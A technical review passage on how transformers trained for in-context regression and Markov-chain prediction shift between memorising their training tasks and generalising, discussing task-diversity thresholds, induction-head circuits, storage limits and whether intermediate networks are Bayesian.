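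The feature learner's solution depends on the training tasks through their average wwᵀ, as in ordinary linear regression. For the kernel learner, the corresponding matrix is D × D and averages over nonlinear features of the tasks, so M has to be compared with D rather than d. In 20 dimensions, the feature set with all terms of degree one and two has 229 members, so 20 tasks would cover every direction for the feature learner but less than a tenth of those the kernel learner uses.

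This lets the kernel learner store more of what is specific to a small pool of tasks. Gu and colleagues find that it can reach a lower error on training tasks than the feature learner when the pool is small and training data are plentiful. The feature learner usually needs fewer training prompts to reach a low error. Its prompts can also be shorter, because the number of examples it needs in each is proportional to d, whereas the kernel learner needs about dᵏ examples to recover the degree-k part of the target function. Gu and colleagues derive their formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but the formulas closely match simulations.

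A transformer that learns its own features has no fixed D, which is another reason not to expect its threshold at M = d.

### Training on part of a sphere

Regression tasks in a small cluster around one vector still vary a little in every direction. A predictor that used only the cluster's mean and covariance would therefore recover any task exactly from d noiseless examples, even one on the opposite side of the space. If covering every direction were enough for a transformer, it too could learn to solve all regression tasks from such a cluster.

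Goddard and colleagues found that transformers don't behave like this. They drew training tasks from a cap of the unit sphere in ten dimensions. The cap contains all unit vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction, so at φ = 180° it is the whole sphere. They trained twelve networks, one for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, on prompts of 50 examples. Every training sequence had its own task drawn from the cap, so a shortage of tasks can't explain any failure. They then tested each network on tasks from narrow bands at every distance from the centre of the cap.

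Without noise, networks trained with φ below about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained with φ of about 120° or more did equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came one step higher, at about 135°. The change stayed near 120° in networks with two, three and ten layers, and in problems with different numbers of dimensions, down to three.

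For wide caps, the networks performed about as well as ordinary least squares, which makes no assumption about where tasks lie. For narrow caps, they were more accurate than least squares on short prompts from inside the cap, so they had learned something useful about the region. But at 15°, the network was less accurate than least squares on long prompts, even for tasks inside the cap. A network may therefore fail outside a narrow cap because it relies on tasks lying inside the cap, or because it never learned to solve for the task accurately, which its training didn't require.

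### A prior wider than the generating distribution

In the original regression problem, the M training tasks came from the generating prior, so no one would expect a network to use a wider distribution. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, the tasks came from a cap, and a network trained on a 120° cap does well on tasks outside it.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap can't do this. Its estimate is an average of points on the cap, so it can lie inside the sphere but not beyond the plane through the cap's edge. Goddard and colleagues argue that the estimate always lies on the cap, which is slightly too strong. For a 120° cap and a test task at 175° from the centre, the smallest squared error such an average can have is 0.25, a quarter of the signal's variance. The network's error was much lower. Even networks trained on 45° caps did better than the optimal predictor on tasks near the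 opposite pole, although they were far from accurate there.

Networks trained on caps of 45° or more also solved tasks whose vectors were shorter than one, although every training vector had a length of exactly one. They had not learned to treat the edge of the cap or the surface of the sphere as a hard limit.

How far these networks extrapolate depends on how we measure it. The table lists each cap's size as a share of the whole sphere.

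| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 10 dimensions | Share in 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 78% | 63% |
| 120° | 94% | 75% |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85% |

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap leaves out only 6% of the sphere, so knowing that tasks come from the cap rather than the whole sphere can lower the total loss over a prompt by at most −log 0.94, or 0.06 nats. Ignoring the edge of the cap therefore barely raises a network's training loss, much as behaving like ridge regression barely raises it for a network with many training tasks.

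But the size of this loss can't be the whole explanation. In three dimensions, the same angle leaves out a quarter of the sphere and the knowledge is worth up to 0.29 nats, but the change still comes at about 120°. In ten dimensions, knowing that the tasks come from a 105° cap is worth about 0.25 nats, and the network specialises. Goddard and colleagues have no theory that predicts the angle, which also varies between problems. It was about 135° in a classification task. In a regression problem whose target was a small nonlinear network, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the target's weights.

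### How the angle and the number of tasks interact

To combine the two kinds of variety, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks using the same twelve angles and finite sets of 4 to 2,048 tasks. Their cut-off for success on tasks opposite the centre of the cap was one hundredth of the largest possible loss, or 4% of the signal's variance.

The results fall into three regions. With few tasks, networks handle the training tasks but not new ones, even from the same cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they handle new tasks only from that cap. With many tasks from a wide cap, they handle new tasks from the whole sphere. The boundary of this last region runs diagonally across the map, so the outcome depends on both the number of tasks and the angle.

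However, spreading the same small number of tasks, M, over a wider cap made networks worse at new tasks from inside the cap, presumably because the training tasks were further apart. A narrow cap takes fewer tasks to fill, but networks trained on it learn less about the rest of the sphere.

Goddard and colleagues trained each network on about 7.4 million sequences and report that all of them had converged. But Carroll and colleagues' network with 128 tasks began to specialise only after twice that many sequences, so longer training might move the boundary towards larger M.

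The span of the training tasks doesn't fully explain success outside the training distribution, though Kwon and colleagues present it as the reason and cite the cap experiments as an example. Even the 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, yet the network trained on it fails on most of the sphere. A transformer is likely to fail on a new task outside the span of its training tasks, and it may also fail on one inside the span.

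### Tasks in text

All these measures of variety start from a list of task vectors or their distribution, and nobody has either for a body of text. Goddard and colleagues note that the angle between two vectors is a natural measure of similarity for linear tasks, but that the right measure for other tasks is much less clear. They hope their results will help explain why language models can do tasks absent from their training data, but they didn't test any language models.

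Turnbull and Simon believe their account applies to in-context learning more widely, but leave natural language to future work. Lu and colleagues point out that language models rarely train on the same text twice, whereas their theory assumes repeated training on a fixed data set. They expect that some of their results, such as the peak in error described earlier, won't carry over.

Kwon and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that in-context learning on language data generally succeeds only when the data comes from the training distribution. They think the span of the training tasks can reconcile this with the more optimistic results from regression, since a task that looks new may be a combination of familiar ones. Researchers can check this in regression by calculating the span, but in text the explanation would fit either outcome, because a success could count as a task inside the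 span and a failure as one outside it. Testing it in text would require a way to decide which tasks a corpus covers before measuring the model's performance.

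## Does the finite-set predictor win if training goes on?

A network that kept lowering its training loss would eventually have to match the finite-set predictor, but researchers disagree about whether transformers trained on many tasks ever do. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the task-diversity threshold, more training brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that such networks are still moving slowly towards the finite-set predictor. Cagnetta and Christensen call the switch to the finite-set predictor inevitable unless something constrains the learner, and Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

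### Training for four times as long

When Raventós and colleagues trained their small model for two million steps instead of 500,000, the threshold stayed near 2¹¹·⁵ tasks.

If the networks above the threshold only needed more time to turn away from ridge regression, and their closest approach to it still followed the M^0.47 law, then training for four times as many steps should raise the threshold by a factor of about 19, since 4^(1/0.47) ≈ 19. If the sum of the learning rates measures training better than the number of steps, the exponent is nearer 0.94, and the threshold should still rise by a factor of 4.4. It didn't move by nearly that much, so needing more time under the same law doesn't explain the networks above it.

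A steeper law is harder to rule out. If the time to the turn grew as M², training four times as long would only double the largest number of tasks at which the turn is seen, and a shift that small would be easy to miss.

### Approaching both predictors at once

Wurgaft and colleagues object that distance from ridge regression is the wrong measure. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks got closer to both predictors during training, but approached the finite-set predictor faster. The relative distance, which is 0 at ridge regression and 1 at the finite-set predictor, therefore kept rising. With 64 tasks, the distance from ridge regression fell and then rose. Wurgaft and colleagues think networks trained on more tasks would probably also start moving away from ridge regression, perhaps after very long training.

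One might suspect that the score rises only because the network is becoming more accurate in general. When distance means mean squared error, we can check this. Let G and F be the answers of ridge regression and the finite-set predictor, and h the network's answers. The relative distance is then exactly

s = (h − G)·(F − G) / |F − G|²,

which is the network's position along the straight line from G to F. Errors at right angles to that line add the same amount to both squared distances and cancel. Suppose the predictors are a squared distance of 1 apart, s rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and the other errors fall from 0.30 to 0.10. The squared distance to ridge regression falls from 0.30 to 0.14, although the network has moved away from ridge regression along the line. The squared distance to the finite-set predictor falls from 1.20 to 0.74. If the distances are not squared, removing the other errors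 lowers the score of a network near ridge regression, so it can't explain a rise in that case either.

The drift is therefore real and compatible with what Raventós and colleagues measured, because their test would reveal a drift only once its effect was larger than the effect of removing other errors.

Wurgaft and colleagues go further and present their result as a refutation, which is too strong. They treat 256 and 512 tasks as above the threshold because those networks still generalised after 100,000 steps, or 12.8 million sequences. Raventós and colleagues defined the threshold by the direction in which more data moves a network, and they found it at about 2,900 tasks for their small model and over 16,000 for the base model. Wurgaft and colleagues also used an eighth of the noise variance that Raventós and colleagues did. Their runs show that a network can generalise until the end of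 training while already drifting away from that behaviour, but not that a network trained on 2¹⁵ tasks would also drift. Their formula also allows a network to generalise indefinitely in practice, because the predicted crossover time can approach infinity as the two predictors become alike.

Cagnetta and Christensen consider a different limit. They argue that a learner must specialise if it is expressive enough, is well optimised and has unlimited data and training time. Their argument shows which predictor fits the training data best, but a transformer of fixed size might be unable to learn it.

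### Markov chains instead of regression vectors

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy provide the best evidence about what happens inside a network when it changes predictor. Their tasks are M Markov chains over ten states. Each chain is a table with one row per current state, listing the probabilities of the ten possible next states. They drew each row uniformly from all possible sets of ten probabilities. A prompt contains up to 256 states from one chain, and the network predicts each state from those before it.

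The generating-prior predictor counts transitions. If the current state has occurred 20 times and state 7 followed it 8 times, the predictor gives state 7 a probability of (8 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.3. The finite-set predictor averages the stored tables. With 128 chains, it is close to its best after about a hundred states, while the generating-prior predictor needs about ten thousand to do comparably well. Each predictor also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs.

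The network has two layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. At every M, the network first learns to predict from overall frequencies. With few chains, it then learns the crude finite-set predictor and gradually the full one. With many chains, it jumps to the generating-prior predictor. With an intermediate number, it jumps to the generating-prior predictor and later drifts to the finite-set predictor, as regression networks do.

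### How the two circuits work

Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 internal connections. They ran it on 512 sequences, recorded the vector each connection carried, and replaced one vector at a time with its average over the batch. They kept the connections whose replacement changed the predictions a lot, cut all the others at once, and adjusted a few by hand. The reduced networks retained much of the original performance.

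The generalising solution is an induction head, a circuit that interpretability researchers had already found in language models. The first attention layer copies the preceding state to each position. The second layer attends to the earlier positions whose copied state matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. This average gives the fraction of times each state has followed the current one, without using a stored list of chains.

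The memorising solution also starts by pairing each state with the one before it. The first perceptron then encodes each pair as a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector. The second perceptron decodes the task vector by combining it with the current state, and outputs the matching row of the stored table. The encoding has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear encoding of the pairs would keep only the frequencies of single states.

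To test this description, they took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain A and inserted it into the network while it processed a sequence from chain B. The network then predicted what chain A would do next from B's current state. They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors. The decoders identified the chain better than expected if the vectors only stored transition counts, at least when M was small enough for the network's width.

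The patching experiment is strong evidence that the decoder relies on the task vector. But Gibson and colleagues traced the generalising circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the memorising ones in a network trained on 32, so they didn't trace one circuit replacing the other within a single run. They did measure attention patterns over whole runs, and the patterns change at the same times as the predictions.

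### A race between circuits

Below about 94 chains, the network goes straight from using frequencies to memorising the chains. Above that number, it forms an induction head first. The change is abrupt. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starts, some formed the head early and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this first threshold as a race between memorisation and the induction head. Memorising takes longer as M grows, while the induction head forms after about the same number of steps whatever M is. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) had earlier proposed a similar kinetic account for in-context classification in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*. As Carroll and colleagues summarise that model, the network learns to use the prompt before it learns to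 remember labels, and a penalty on the induction mechanism can later cause memorisation to replace it.

A race has a winner because the circuits share one output. Suppose the network's prediction is roughly

θ × (prediction of circuit a) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of circuit b).

Training raises θ when circuit a predicts better. Each circuit's gradient is also proportional to its share of the output, so the circuit that falls behind learns even more slowly. An early lead can therefore determine which circuit forms, even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss.

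Gibson and colleagues also explain the fixed formation time. Attention to the previous state and the matching step are each of little use without the other, so the loss is nearly flat at first. They analysed a simplified transformer trained on unlimited chains and found small correlations in the sequences that cause training to strengthen both parts. For example, a state is slightly more likely than average to return two steps later. Once both parts are strong enough, the loss drops suddenly. These correlations come from typical chains, not from the particular list, so M does not affect the formation time. The analysis also predicts how the formation time depends on prompt length, but that prediction fails for the position encoding that the main network uses.

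They tested the race explanation by changing how quickly the network learned each solution. Reducing the gradient for previous-state attention to a tenth, without directly altering the network's outputs, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second perceptron the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. The first intervention is the cleaner test, because the second not only speeds up memorising but also removes the problem of recognising the chain, which changes what the network has to learn.

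The race explains which solution comes first, but not why a network that has formed an induction head would keep it when the memorising circuit can still lower the training loss.

### A limit on storage

For that, Gibson and colleagues propose a second threshold. They measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the generating-prior predictor, which is possible only if the network has stored something about its chains. The wait grows roughly as

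(M₂ − M)^(−2), with M₂ ≈ 7,000,

so it would become infinite at 7,000 chains. Apart from an offset in the fit, going from 1,000 chains to 6,000 makes the wait 36 times as long, and going from 6,000 to 6,900 multiplies it by another hundred. As an earlier section described, networks with more than about 2⁸ chains store only some of them, and a straight line through the stored share reaches zero near 5,000. The two estimates agree about as well as one could expect from extrapolations.

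Neither shows directly that memorising stops. The fit estimates the position of the divergence, its exponent, its scale and an offset from medians of four runs. Over a limited range of M, a steep power law that never becomes infinite could look much the same. The paper presents the upper threshold as a hypothesis, because the loss is still falling slowly when the runs end.

Their explanation is that the network can no longer represent and retrieve so many tables. To study this, they built a minimal model of the memorising circuit alone and varied its parts. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed the number of chains at which the model stopped beating the generating-prior predictor. Removing a hidden layer from the decoder cut that number about tenfold, and widening the task vector raised it. These results suggest that recognising the chain is easier than retrieving its table.

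The size of the full network makes a storage limit plausible. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, and the network has about 91,000 weights, by my count from the stated dimensions. Listing 256 chains therefore takes about a quarter as many numbers as the network has weights, and listing 5,000 takes about five times as many.

But fixed capacity alone wouldn't make the stored share fall to zero. A network could store as many chains as fit and use its induction head for the rest. The share would then fall in proportion to 1/M, and the network would always do slightly better than the generating-prior predictor. The minimal model has no induction head to use for the rest, which may be why, with a decoder as shallow as the full network's, it stops at hundreds of chains or fewer, far below 7,000. Something else has to explain why the full network would lose even the chains it has room for.

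### Does the limit carry over to regression?

The two problems show the same broad pattern but differ in the details. The paths that Carroll and colleagues traced bend gradually towards ridge regression as M grows, with no sign of the split into two groups that appears near 94 chains in the other problem. They didn't trace circuits, which they suggest as future work, so nobody can yet identify which part of their networks runs out of capacity.

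Comparing the number of values needed to list the tasks with the number of weights also makes a storage limit less likely in regression. Carroll and colleagues' networks stayed near ridge regression when trained on 362 or more tasks. The vectors for 362 tasks contain 2,896 numbers, about 0.1% of the network's 2.65 million weights. For the base model of Raventós and colleagues, the task vectors at the threshold contain about a tenth to a sixth as many numbers as there are weights in the model's layers.

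The reward for specialising also shrinks at different rates. Relative to a predictor that already knows the task, the generating-prior predictor loses as many nats over a whole prompt as the prompt reveals about its task, and the finite-set predictor loses at most log M. For a 256-state Markov prompt, a rough calculation puts the first loss at 50 nats, while the second is at most log 7,000, or 8.9 nats, at the supposed limit of 7,000 tasks. More than four fifths of the possible gain remains at that limit, so a vanishing reward can't be what stops the network from specialising.

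In the base model's regression problem, a full prompt reveals about 15 nats, and log 2¹⁵ is 10.4, so only about a third of the gain is left at the threshold. The shrinking gain could therefore explain part of that threshold, although the count in nats is only a guide because these networks train on squared error. It explains less in Carroll and colleagues' runs, which had less noise and far fewer tasks at the threshold, so about two thirds of the gain was still available. Neither the gain nor the number of tasks explains why transience ends in those runs.

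### Five clocks

Several laws describe how specialisation slows as M grows, and they seem to disagree. Each one times a different event.

| Event | Problem | Growth with M | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to ridge regression | Regression, small model | M^0.47, up to 2¹⁰ tasks | Training steps |
| Lowest new-task loss | Regression, nested task sets | About M^0.75, unevenly | Training steps |
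| Halfway point between the predictors | Urns | Faster than M | Training steps |
| Training loss first beats the generating-prior predictor, after the induction head forms | Markov chains | (7,000 − M)^(−2) | Training steps |
| Enough data to learn the task set | Topics | M | Words in distinct documents |

The first two events mark the start of a departure from ridge regression. The network's squared distance from ridge regression is s²|F − G|² plus its other errors. This distance stops falling when the first term grows faster than the other errors shrink, which can happen while s is still small. If two networks specialise at the same rate, the distance will therefore stop falling later for the one that learns ridge regression more slowly.

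If the halfway time grew as, say, M², going from 64 tasks to 512 would make it 64 times later, whereas the M^0.47 law makes the closest approach only 2.7 times later. Networks with more tasks would then spend a larger share of their training between the two points. This fits the slow drift that Wurgaft and colleagues found, but they measured the halfway point with urns, so combining the two exponents would not give a reliable forecast for regression.

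Cagnetta and Christensen's linear law measures the information in distinct documents, not training time, so a transformer can take much longer to specialise without contradicting it.

Only the Markov-chain law predicts a finite M at which specialising stops. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the crossover time is finite whenever the finite-set predictor has any advantage. The free-energy argument of Carroll and colleagues implies the same, so they describe the end of transience as something their theory still has to explain.

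### Capacity, weight decay and the learning rate

Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations, the first of which is limited capacity. Capacity may play some part, since their smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds. But this explanation requires that their main network be unable to approximate the finite-set predictor at only about 256 tasks. If the network is unable to, the difficulty is more likely in comparing every stored vector with the prompt than in storing the vectors. One could test the capacity explanation by training the same network to copy the finite-set predictor's answers. If it succeeded, lack of capacity couldn't be the reason that ordinary training doesn't produce that predictor.

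They also consider too little training, but note that, near the threshold, the lowest new-task loss comes well before the end.

A third possibility is that the networks lose the ability to change. In the earlier study of networks trained on unlimited tasks, many weights in the normalisation layers collapsed to zero late in training. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the late fall in estimated complexity comes at roughly the time when networks near the threshold should move away from ridge regression. A network trained on many tasks might therefore reach that point only after it has lost the flexibility to learn a new solution. The only evidence is this rough match in timing, but the explanation would account for a sudden end to transience in a network with plenty of capacity.

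Their last suggestion is that gradient descent follows some principle other than Bayesian updating. Weight decay is one way this could happen. In the Bayesian accounts, the preference for simple solutions weakens relative to the evidence as data accumulate, so it can only delay the switch, whereas weight decay has the same strength at every step. If the finite-set solution needs larger weights, and the resulting penalty exceeds its advantage in loss, further training will never favor it. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that more weight decay lowers the threshold. But neither they nor Carroll and colleagues used weight decay in their main experiments, so it can't explain the thresholds there.

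Weight decay might explain part of the Markov-chain result. Gibson and colleagues used mild weight decay, which by itself would shrink an unused weight to 37% of its size over a million steps. Storing one more chain helps with only one in M sequences, so the benefit falls as M grows, while the weight penalty for storing it stays about the same. Beyond some M, the penalty would outweigh the benefit for every chain, and the share of chains stored would fall to zero. A fixed storage capacity would not have this effect. Repeating the runs without weight decay would show how much of the second threshold remains.

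The learning rate makes every long run harder to interpret. Raventós and colleagues lowered it to zero, which could hide a slow departure from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues kept it constant after the warm-up, which can leave networks partway to the finite-set predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this effect with Geman and Geman's classical result on random sampling, that a system is more likely to reach its best state if it is cooled slowly. By this analogy, which they call very rough, a constant learning rate keeps the weights too noisy to settle into a precise solution. A network that stays near ridge regression under one schedule might therefore leave it under another.

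So "inevitable" is too strong for transformers of fixed size. The finite-set predictor always has a lower loss, and networks can move towards it for a long time before their distance from ridge regression grows. But no experiment here shows a regression network well above the threshold completing the switch, and there are several plausible reasons it might not.

### Separate circuits or one function learned by degrees

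Turnbull and Simon explain the same transition as the network learning one function piece by piece, without competition. Gibson and colleagues describe two circuits that compete for the same output. The accounts could be compatible, since the first describes how the network's answers change and the second describes the parts that produce them.

The two accounts conflict over whether learning one solution hinders learning the other. In a kernel machine, each component is learned at a rate that doesn't depend on the progress of the rest, so slowing the early components wouldn't help the later ones. In the race account, slowing the induction head lets the memorising circuit win at larger M, which Gibson and colleagues observed. The picture of independent components is therefore incomplete, at least for Markov chains.

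But their other results weaken the link between predictors and circuits. When they trained the minimal model on very many chains and gave the task vector about a hundred dimensions, enough to hold a full transition table, it came close to the generating-prior predictor without an induction head. A full transformer restricted to uniform attention in its second layer also went through all the phases once it was wide enough. So the same encoder, pooling step and decoder can produce either predictor. A network could move from one to the other by gradually changing how its decoder responds to the task vector, which is much closer to Turnbull and Simon's account.

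The partly specialised networks could help distinguish the two accounts. If a network stores chains one by one, its advantage over the generating-prior predictor should be large on some chains and absent on the others, whereas if it learns one function gradually, the advantage should grow on most chains together. The reported share of stored chains doesn't settle this, because it counts every chain on which the advantage exceeds 0.001 nats per state. A small improvement spread over all chains would also push more and more of them past that cut-off. The full distribution of advantages would distinguish the two cases, and one could measure the same thing task by task in regression.

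Regression networks also allow a more direct test while their answers are moving away from ridge regression's. If a separate circuit causes the change, removing it should restore ridge regression's answers on both training tasks and new ones. If the network has only one mechanism, whose answers shift increasingly towards the stored tasks, removing any part of it should damage the answers on both.

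## Is a model between the two predictors Bayesian about any prior?

Some networks finish training with predictions between those of ridge regression and the finite-set predictor. These predictions could still be Bayesian under a prior other than the list of M tasks or the Gaussian, but there may be no prior that reproduces them.

We can say that a network has a prior over tasks only if the posterior mean under a single distribution p(w) matches the network's answers to every prompt, short or long, from a training task or a new one. A match on one prompt is weak evidence, because different priors can give the same posterior mean. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the prompt contains one observation, with x = (1, 1) and y = 1. A Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior, which combines a narrow peak with a broad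 distribution, both give the posterior mean (0.5, 0.5), so a network that outputs only means would answer this prompt identically under either.

Two priors can't agree on every prompt, though. Fix the inputs X so that they cover every direction, and let m(y) be the probability density that a prior gives to the targets y. Then

E[Xw | y] = y + σ²∇log m(y).

The posterior means on the left determine the slope of log m everywhere, and therefore m itself. Since m is the prior blurred by noise of known size, only one prior could have produced it.

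The formula also gives a check that doesn't require a candidate prior. Let ŷⱼ be the answer when the input of example j appears again as the query. Differentiating gives

σ² ∂ŷⱼ/∂yₖ = Cov(w·xⱼ, w·xₖ | prompt),

which is the same if j and k trade places. A small change in one target must therefore affect the answer at another example's input exactly as much as the reverse. The order of the examples can't matter either, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods. Panwar and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, shuffled the examples for a transformer trained on unlimited regression tasks and found that its accuracy didn't change.

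### Blurred memory

A network trained on many tasks might store each one only approximately. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced every stored task with a Gaussian bump of variance ε² centred on it. Each bump produces its own ridge estimate, shrunk towards that task instead of towards zero. The blurred predictor averages these estimates, giving more weight to the bumps that fit the prompt better.

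With stored tasks −0.5 and 1.5 and ε² = 0.25, the blurred estimate is 0.65 after one observation of 0.6 and 0.64 after four such observations. The finite-set predictor gives 0.88 and 1.42 for the same data. The blurred estimate can approach the observed value because the bumps put some probability on every possible task.

Very narrow bumps reproduce the finite-set predictor, and very wide ones give a prior much broader than the Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues searched by simulation for the width with the lowest loss on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more pretraining tasks, their base model still did better on new tasks than the best blurred predictor. This was a demanding comparison, because a network with an imprecise memory would not necessarily blur the tasks by the width that works best.

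Below 2¹³ tasks, the comparison doesn't rule out blurred memory, and this range includes networks clearly between the two predictors, such as the one trained on 1,024 tasks. The experiment also rules out only blurring in which the centres stay fixed, so that adding bumps makes the prior wider than the generating prior. If the centres instead moved towards the origin as the bumps widened, keeping the total variance at one, the most blurred prior would be the standard Gaussian itself, and no network could beat the best blurred predictor on new tasks.

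### Tasks from a Laplace distribution

Transformers may approach ridge regression because something in their design favours it, whatever distribution the tasks come from. Raventós and colleagues repeated the threshold experiment with tasks whose components came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The best predictor for such tasks shrinks small components more strongly than ridge regression does, and large ones less.

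Raventós and colleagues had no simple formula for the optimal predictor for Laplace tasks, so they trained the base model on unlimited Laplace tasks as a reference. The threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Above it, more training data improved the networks on new Laplace tasks. They conclude that these networks learn the optimal predictor for the distribution that generated their tasks, as they do in the Gaussian case.

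That is evidence against a built-in preference for ridge regression. It also fits poorly with the idea that networks generalise because they learn only the mean and covariance of their tasks, since such a learner would use ridge regression here too. A network that matches the Laplace predictor must have learned some of the higher-order structure that the tasks share with the distribution that generated them, without learning the details specific to the sampled tasks.

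But the test may not be very sensitive. The reference is another transformer, so it would share any weakness of the architecture. The experiment also compares losses with this reference, not with ridge regression, which might do only slightly worse. The two predictors differ mainly on short prompts, because on long ones the examples outweigh the prior.

### A prior with two parts

Another candidate prior is a mixture of the two original ones. With probability π, a prompt's task is one of the M pretraining tasks, each equally likely. Otherwise, it is a new task drawn from the Gaussian.

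To find its answers, we need the probability of the examples under each part. Up to a constant that cancels, these are

m_F = (1/M) Σᵢ exp(−Rᵢ/2σ²),

m_G = det(I + XᵀX/σ²)^(−1/2) × exp(−[ |y − Xŵ|² + σ²|ŵ|² ] / 2σ²),

where Rᵢ is again the sum of squared residuals for stored task i and ŵ is the ridge estimate. The determinant is the price the Gaussian pays for spreading its probability over so many tasks. By Bayes' rule, the finite set's share after the prompt is

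ρ = πm_F / (πm_F + (1 − π)m_G),

and the posterior mean is ρ times the finite-set estimate plus 1 − ρ times the ridge estimate. The answer is therefore an average of the two predictors, but its weights change with every example.

This example reuses the stored tasks −0.5 and 1.5, with σ² = 0.25 and π = 0.5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.6, m_F is 0.143 and m_G is 0.387, so the finite set's share falls from 0.5 to 0.27. After four such examples, m_F is 0.0008 and m_G is 0.205, and the share is 0.004. The table also covers prompts from the stored task 1.5, with y = 1.5 each time, and gives the answers of a fixed equal-weight average.

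| Observed y | Identical examples | Finite set's share ρ | Answer with the mixed prior | Answer with fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (stored task) | 1 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 (stored task) | 4 | 0.86 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 1.5 (stored task) | 16 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 0.6 (new task) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 (new task) | 4 | 0.004 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 (new task) | 16 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.59 | 1.05 |

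The share rises slowly on the stored task because the Gaussian also fits the examples well, and only the determinant, whose logarithm grows slowly, counts against it. The share falls quickly on the new task because every example adds to the misfit of the nearest stored task.

A learner with a mixed prior, which puts weight π on the finite set of training tasks and 1 − π on the generating prior, would be nearly optimal on training tasks and still work on new ones. Its total loss on a prompt exceeds that of the finite-set predictor by at most −log π nats and that of the generating-prior predictor by at most −log(1 − π) nats. With equal weights, both limits are 0.69 nats.

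Transformers can learn to shift weight between two priors in this way. Panwar and colleagues trained one on ten-dimensional tasks drawn from an equal mixture of two Gaussians. The first entry of the task vector was always 3 under one Gaussian and −3 under the other, and the remaining entries were standard normal under both. At every prompt length, the transformer's error and the regression vectors implied by its answers matched those of the Bayesian predictor for the mixture. They conclude that changing the weights on the two Gaussians both identifies the kind of task and solves it, so a transformer doesn't need a separate first step to recognise the task.

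In that experiment, however, the mixture was the actual training distribution. A network trained on M fixed tasks never receives a prompt from the Gaussian part, so training does not directly favor keeping that part.

The networks that fall between the two predictors don't seem to be Bayesian about a mixed prior, which would put some weight on the finite set of pretraining tasks and the rest on the Gaussian that generated them. In Panwar and colleagues' runs on the original regression problem, networks trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks matched neither predictor on new tasks, even with the full prompt of 15 examples. By a rough calculation for 256 tasks, a full prompt from a new task supplies about 40 nats of evidence against the finite set. A learner with a mixed prior would therefore agree with ridge regression by the end of the prompt, unless the Gaussian's starting weight was around e⁻⁴⁰.

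### Weights that ignore the prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues also describe a network's answers as an average of the two predictors, but in their formula the weights depend only on the number of tasks and the amount of training. A network halfway through the transition gives each predictor a weight of 0.5 on every prompt, as in the last column of the table.

No prior over tasks has this average as its posterior mean. On a very long prompt, a posterior mean settles on the task closest to the true one among those that the prior allows. With equal weights and a true task of 0.6, the average settles halfway between 0.6 and 1.5, at 1.05, so the prior would have to allow 1.05. But then a prompt whose true task is 1.05 should lead to 1.05, and the average goes to 1.275 instead. The same contradiction arises for any fixed weight between 0 and 1. (The average does pass the checks on order and symmetry,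 because both of its parts do. Passing them is necessary for holding a prior but not sufficient.)

Wurgaft and colleagues intend a prior over the two predictors, not over tasks, which a learner updates during training. Strictly, the current prompt is still evidence about which predictor is right, so Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by m_F/m_G, as for the mixed prior, and the collapse on new tasks would return.

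Leaving this factor out is defensible on their account, in which a network learns so little from each sequence that one more hardly changes the odds. But the account then treats the prompt unevenly, because each predictor uses it fully as evidence about which task generated it, while the odds between the predictors don't depend on it at all.

### Why training tasks can't settle it

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from training tasks, where a mixed prior and a fixed average are hard to tell apart. Both predictors approach the true task as the prompt grows, so by the time the mixed prior's weights have moved far from their starting values, the two predictors nearly agree and the weights have little effect on the prediction.

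Fitting the weight can also make most of the remaining difference between a fixed weight and a mixed prior hard to detect. In the table's three rows for the stored task, a fixed weight of 0.75 on the finite-set predictor would match the mixed prior's answers to within 0.01. In the last row for the new task, the two would differ by 0.68. A close fit on training tasks is therefore compatible with either description.

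A better test would follow the weight along individual prompts. It could use Panwar and colleagues' method for finding a network's implied regression vector, which attaches each of 2d test inputs to the same prompt, records the network's answers, and solves for the vector that best fits them. Let h be this vector, and let F and G be the finite-set and ridge estimates from the same examples. After every example, one would calculate the relative distance s as in the previous section, but from these vectors, so that s is 0 when h equals G and 1 when h equals F. Training tasks and new tasks would be measured separately. If the network averages the predictors with fixed weights, s should stay level and be the same for both kinds of prompt. With a mixed prior, s should rise towards 1 on training tasks and fall towards 0 on new ones.

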